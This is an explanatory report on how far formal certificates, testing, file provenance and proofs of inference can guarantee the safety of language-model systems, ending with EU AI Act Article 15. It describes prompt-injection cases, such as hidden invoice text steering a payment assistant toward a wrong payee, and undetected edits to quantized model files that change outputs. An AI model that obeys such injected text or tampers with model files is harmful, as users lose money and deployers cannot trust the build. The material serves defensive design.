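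A claim that leaves out any of these is easy to misread. For example, "verified at eight bits" could describe the SmolLM2 result, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the whole model withstands changes to the prompt.

### Why certificates do not add up

Suppose a small classifier screens messages before they reach a language model, and a verifier has proved that the classifier blocks every listed rewording of a known attack. The proof doesn't cover how the model replies to the messages that get through. The model could answer an innocent question with dangerous advice even though the proof is correct.

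Verifying two components separately also doesn't always verify their combination. If the first always outputs a number between 0 and 2, but the second's certificate assumes an input between 0 and 1, both certificates can be correct while the combination remains unproved. When each certificate covers only some inputs, the two together may cover fewer. If one covers 90% of messages and the other covers 80%, both hold on between 70% and 80% of messages, depending on how much the messages they miss overlap.

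Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives a formula for combining stability certificates along a chain of components. Each component i has a margin m_i, the largest change at its input that leaves its decision unaltered, and a gain g_i, the most by which it can enlarge a change. The whole chain tolerates an initial change of

B = min over i of m_i / (g_1 × … × g_(i−1)).

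If a chain has three components with margins 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and the first two have gains of 2 and 10, the three quotients are 0.3, 0.4/2 = 0.2 and 1/(2 × 10) = 0.05. The chain tolerates a change of 0.05, the smallest of the three. Koomullil has checked the two-component case in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and has specified the general case but not yet checked it.

The formula needs a gain for every component except the last. The earlier interval estimate of SmolLM2's gain is so large that placing any component after the model would leave the chain with almost no tolerance for change.

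A component that handles every possible input correctly avoids this problem because it needs no guarantee from the components before it. Koomullil applies this idea to AI agents. The language model only proposes actions, in a fixed format, and a small program permits or blocks each one after checking conditions that must hold before and after it. In a test on a sandboxed file system, the program blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, below Koomullil's target of 95%. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The program did not block any legitimate deletions or similar actions.

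The remaining third got through because the conditions did not cover them. A proof that a program enforces its conditions doesn't show that the conditions are the right ones. Koomullil, who works at the company Ascendr, reports that the logs showed which conditions to extend.

### A hypothetical payment assistant

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a company's phone assistant runs a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on the device, with four-bit weights and 16-bit floating-point activations. Users can ask it questions, show it documents and tell it to send money. Each request goes through three components.

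1. A small classifier reads only what the user typed and decides whether it asks for a payment.
2. The language model reads the message and any attached documents. It writes a reply and may propose a payment, as a record with a payee and an amount.
3. A payment gate, which is an ordinary program, rejects the proposal if the classifier answered "no payment". Otherwise it pays up to €20 to a saved contact, and no more than €60 a day in total. For any other payment, it shows the payee and amount on its own confirmation screen and waits for the user.

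The evidence differs from one part to the next.

| Part | Evidence the company could have | What it may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | A hash, plus a record of how the company made the file | The phone holds the file that the company tested | How that file behaves |
| Classifier | Certificates for listed word replacements around sample messages | Its decision on those messages survives the listed replacements | Other wordings, and whether the decision is right |
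| Language model | Tests on sampled conversations | A bound on the failure rate for similar conversations | Unusual or hostile prompts |
| Payment gate | A proof that covers every possible proposal | No payment breaks the limits without confirmation | Whether the user wanted the payment |
| Arithmetic on the phone | Tests on each supported phone | The results on those phones | Other phones and later software updates |

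The gate has the strongest guarantee, and its proof doesn't involve a neural network. The guarantee holds regardless of what the model writes or how the phone rounds, because the gate compares whole numbers of cents. It assumes that nothing else on the phone can send money and that the confirmation screen shows the actual payment record instead of a description written by the model.

The gate also makes the classifier's certificate more useful. Suppose a verifier has proved that the classifier outputs "no payment" for every listed rewording of "What does this invoice say?" The gate blocks all payments after that output, so none of these messages can lead to a payment, even if the invoice contains hidden instructions to send money. This guarantees something about the whole system's actions without verifying the language model. The model's text remains unbounded, so it could still misstate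 the amount due or falsely state that a payment has been made.

The protection is weaker if the user types "Pay this invoice". The classifier correctly allows a payment, but hidden text in the invoice could make the model propose the wrong payee. The gate would ask for confirmation if that payee is new. If the payee is one of the user's contacts, up to €20 could go to the wrong person, and repeated mistakes could cost €60 in a day.

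Testing would not replace these limits. Even if 5,000 sampled conversations produced no wrong proposals, the earlier bound of about 0.06% would still allow up to about 600 in a million similar conversations, and hostile messages could cause them more often. BEAVER could bound the risk of a bad reply to a fixed prompt, but users write their own prompts.

The company could reasonably release this version, relying on testing for the quality of the replies and on the gate to limit the size of any loss. When the assistant's confidence is low, it can open the phone's ordinary payment form for the user to fill in. The company should not deploy a version that has no gate and sends any amount to any payee without confirmation. A single bad output from an unverified model could then empty an account, and neither the classifier's certificate nor the test results would limit the loss.

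### Acting only on certified inputs

The company could also run a verifier during use and let the assistant start a payment only when the verifier certifies the classifier's answer. Only the answer "payment" needs this check, since "no payment" leads to no action.

If at most two words can change, the phone can run the model on every version of the message. In the earlier example, each of the 20 words has five options, including the original. Changing one word gives 20 × 4 = 80 new versions, and changing two gives 190 × 16 = 3,040, for a total of 3,121 with the original message. A classifier with a million parameters would need about 125 billion operations to process them all, or about an eighth of a second at a trillion operations per second. The language model would need more than three minutes to process them all, even if it produced only the first token of each reply.

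Running every version also tests the arithmetic that the phone uses. The classifier should process the versions one at a time or compute in integers, because batch size can change floating-point results.

Requiring a certificate also excludes some correctly classified requests. Suppose 1,000 messages ask for a payment and 9,000 do not. The classifier correctly identifies 940 of the requests, and the check succeeds for 700 of those. It also misclassifies 45 other messages as payment requests, and 10 of these pass the check. Requiring a certificate therefore reduces the false triggers from 45 to 10, but it also sends 240 genuine requests, about a quarter of those identified, to the ordinary payment form. The classifier gives the same wrong answer for every listed rewording of the remaining 10 messages, so no robustness check of this kind would catch these errors.

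Published results for images suggest a similar drawback. A system that used the AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and acted only on certified images would reject about 18% of the images it classifies correctly. The verifier took about 26 seconds per image, which is too slow for most uses. A deployer who wants certificates during use needs a faster method, which will often certify fewer inputs.

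Some networks can answer "abstain", and their design guarantees that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other get the same answer unless the network abstains on at least one of them. According to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, such networks can be ten times faster than randomised smoothing, but the approach works with fewer architectures and often certifies smaller regions.

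An attacker could try to trigger a refusal by wording a message so that it fails certification, which would force the user to fall back on the ordinary payment form. That form therefore has to work well enough for frequent use.

### Whether certified robustness implies security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, mainly because a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. It doesn't show that the current answer is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. An attacker may already have changed the input enough to produce a wrong answer, and the changed input can still receive a certificate. Researchers can rule this out in experiments because they know the correct answers, but those answers aren't available in deployment.

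The certificates can also help attackers, who can skip the region inside a certified radius because no attack there can succeed. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. In the payment example, however, anyone with the app could tell whether a message passed the check by seeing whether the ordinary payment form opens.

Attackers can also make kinds of changes that the certificate does not cover. In a 2,048-dimensional embedding, a certificate for every change of Euclidean length up to 1 covers only 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022 per coordinate if the attacker changes all coordinates equally. A box certificate, which allows each coordinate to change by up to ε, covers a length of 0.045 at ε = 0.001 when the change is spread evenly, but only 0.001 when it falls on one coordinate. Rotating an image or rewriting a sentence may produce a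 change that neither certificate covers.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that the guarantee may amount to "security theatre", because a deployer who believes that a model is certified might neglect other defences. They answer the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement by arguing that the word "guarantee" encourages complacency. They support this with an analogy to differential privacy, where companies have an incentive to use privacy guarantees as advertising, rather than with a study of how deployers respond to robustness certificates.

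A better reply uses the symmetry of distance. Suppose an attacker can change at most two words, and the phone has verified that the classifier's answer stays the same for every version of the received message with up to two listed replacements. If the replacement lists work in both directions, the user's original message is one of those versions, so it gets the same answer as the received message. The company can't tell whether an attack took place, but it doesn't need to. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant against an attacker limited in this way.

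This reply depends on the limit being real, which is a reasonable assumption for sensor noise or for a channel that can corrupt only a few words. It fails for an attacker who writes the whole invoice. The critique is therefore strongest for language models, whose attackers usually choose their own text. In the payment example, the gate protects against such attackers much better than the classifier's certificate does.

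Cullen and colleagues also suggest that the absence of a certificate is the most reliable information current methods provide. That fits the policy of sending uncertified requests to a fallback. A certificate would be one condition for acting, alongside the payment limits, but would not by itself establish that the request is genuine.

### Tracing a quantized file to its source

A certificate applies to one build, so the deployer has to know which file is running and where it came from. Many people download quantized models prepared by someone other than the original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) covers the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for running compressed models on personal devices. It examines whether an outsider could recreate one representative file from each repository, bit for bit.

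Meeting the standard requires the original weights, the quantization settings, any calibration data and the software environment used to run the quantizer. None of the 198 repositories with suitable files recorded enough to meet it. All of them omitted the environment, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories, including those whose weights were published in a separate repository for the base model.

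The files are not necessarily impossible to recreate. Liu and Tsai tried eight four-bit and eight-bit files from four repositories of Qwen models. With only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. They then supplied two missing details:

- the format of each weight matrix, since a file labelled as four-bit can keep some matrices at higher precision;
- whether the compiler had combined multiplications and additions into single operations, which round once instead of twice.

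With these, seven of the eight files matched on x86 processors and five matched on an ARM processor. Two of the ARM failures came only from differences in how blocks of zeros were stored. The file that failed on both types of processor came from an older version of the software.

Liu and Tsai also recomputed one model's calibration statistics from the same text, but none of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the originals. Using the recomputed values changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself. The compiler problem is easier to fix, because one setting made the tested four-bit and five-bit files identical on both kinds of processor, with no measurable loss of quality on the model they checked.

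A digital signature on the quantized file proves who published it, but a dishonest publisher can sign an altered file. Comparing the altered file with an honest rebuild may not reveal the change either, if different environments already produce slightly different files. Liu and Tsai made small edits to one token's embedding that changed a model's next word in two of three trials, and their statistical tests did not detect the edits. An exact match with an honest rebuild would rule out such edits, but it would not reveal an attack planted in the original weights, because honest quantization reproduces that too.

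How much a four-bit file's origin matters depends on what the deployer has verified. If a verifier has analysed the file directly, the certificate holds wherever the file came from, and a hash is enough to identify the file. If the evidence is for the 16-bit original, the deployer has to establish that the four-bit file derives from it, and then bound the effect of rounding, before applying the original's certificate to the four-bit file. A company that quantizes its own model, like the one in the payment example, can record the necessary details when it makes the file.

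### Proofs of which model ran

A hash identifies a file on a device that the deployer controls. When the model runs on a provider's server, the customer can't inspect the file, and the provider could quietly substitute a cheaper or more heavily quantized model. Cryptographic proofs of inference address this problem. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026.

As Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes it, the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a short proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. The check fails if the reply came from a different model.

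Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, in a version with four-bit weights and integer arithmetic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports these measurements on one H100 graphics card:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
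| Time to check a proof on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Preparation for each model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 to 94 times as much |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic. FlashProve is much faster, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and supports only models that send each token to a few experts, which excludes SmolLM2.

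The proofs also cover only the integer version of the model, with no random choice of words. Ticong reports a test in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* in which none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or accept a looser check. Anthropic used Lean to prove that the FlashProve protocol is sound, but that proof does not cover the fast C++ program that most users would run to check replies.

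In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), Song, an independent researcher, tries to remove some of these restrictions. The system is meant to work with the number formats and random sampling that providers already use, and to confirm the advertised precision as well as the model. Song reports that a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes 450 seconds of GPU time, which is far from practical for everyday requests.

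These proofs show only which build produced a reply, not whether the model is robust. If a hostile invoice causes an approved model to propose the wrong payment, the proof for that reply is still valid, because the approved model did produce it. A proof of inference could still complement a robustness certificate. If a verifier had certified the same integer program that the provider committed to, a valid proof would show that the certificate applies to a particular reply. In the payment example, the company might use such a proof if the phone passed difficult questions to a larger model in the cloud.

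### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail.

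Article 15 does not mention formal proof, certified radii or any particular verification method. Either a certificate or test results could support a claim of robustness. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, an unofficial compliance guide, lists documented error rates and robustness test reports as evidence. The payment gate and the fallback form would count as fail-safe measures in the ordinary sense, though a regulator would decide whether they are enough.

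These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons for changing the rules. Article 15 leaves the measurement of robustness to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage.

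The payment assistant may fall outside Article 15. Under the 2026 regulation, a system intended only for user assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function, so the assistant would probably not count as a safety component of the phone. The stand-alone high-risk category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Sending money on a user's instructions does not obviously fall into any of these areas. An assistant that also assessed whether the user should get a loan could be high-risk.

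ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and Article 15 does not refer to this one. Neither text therefore requires the company to prove its model robust, although a customer could require the ISO methodology in a contract.
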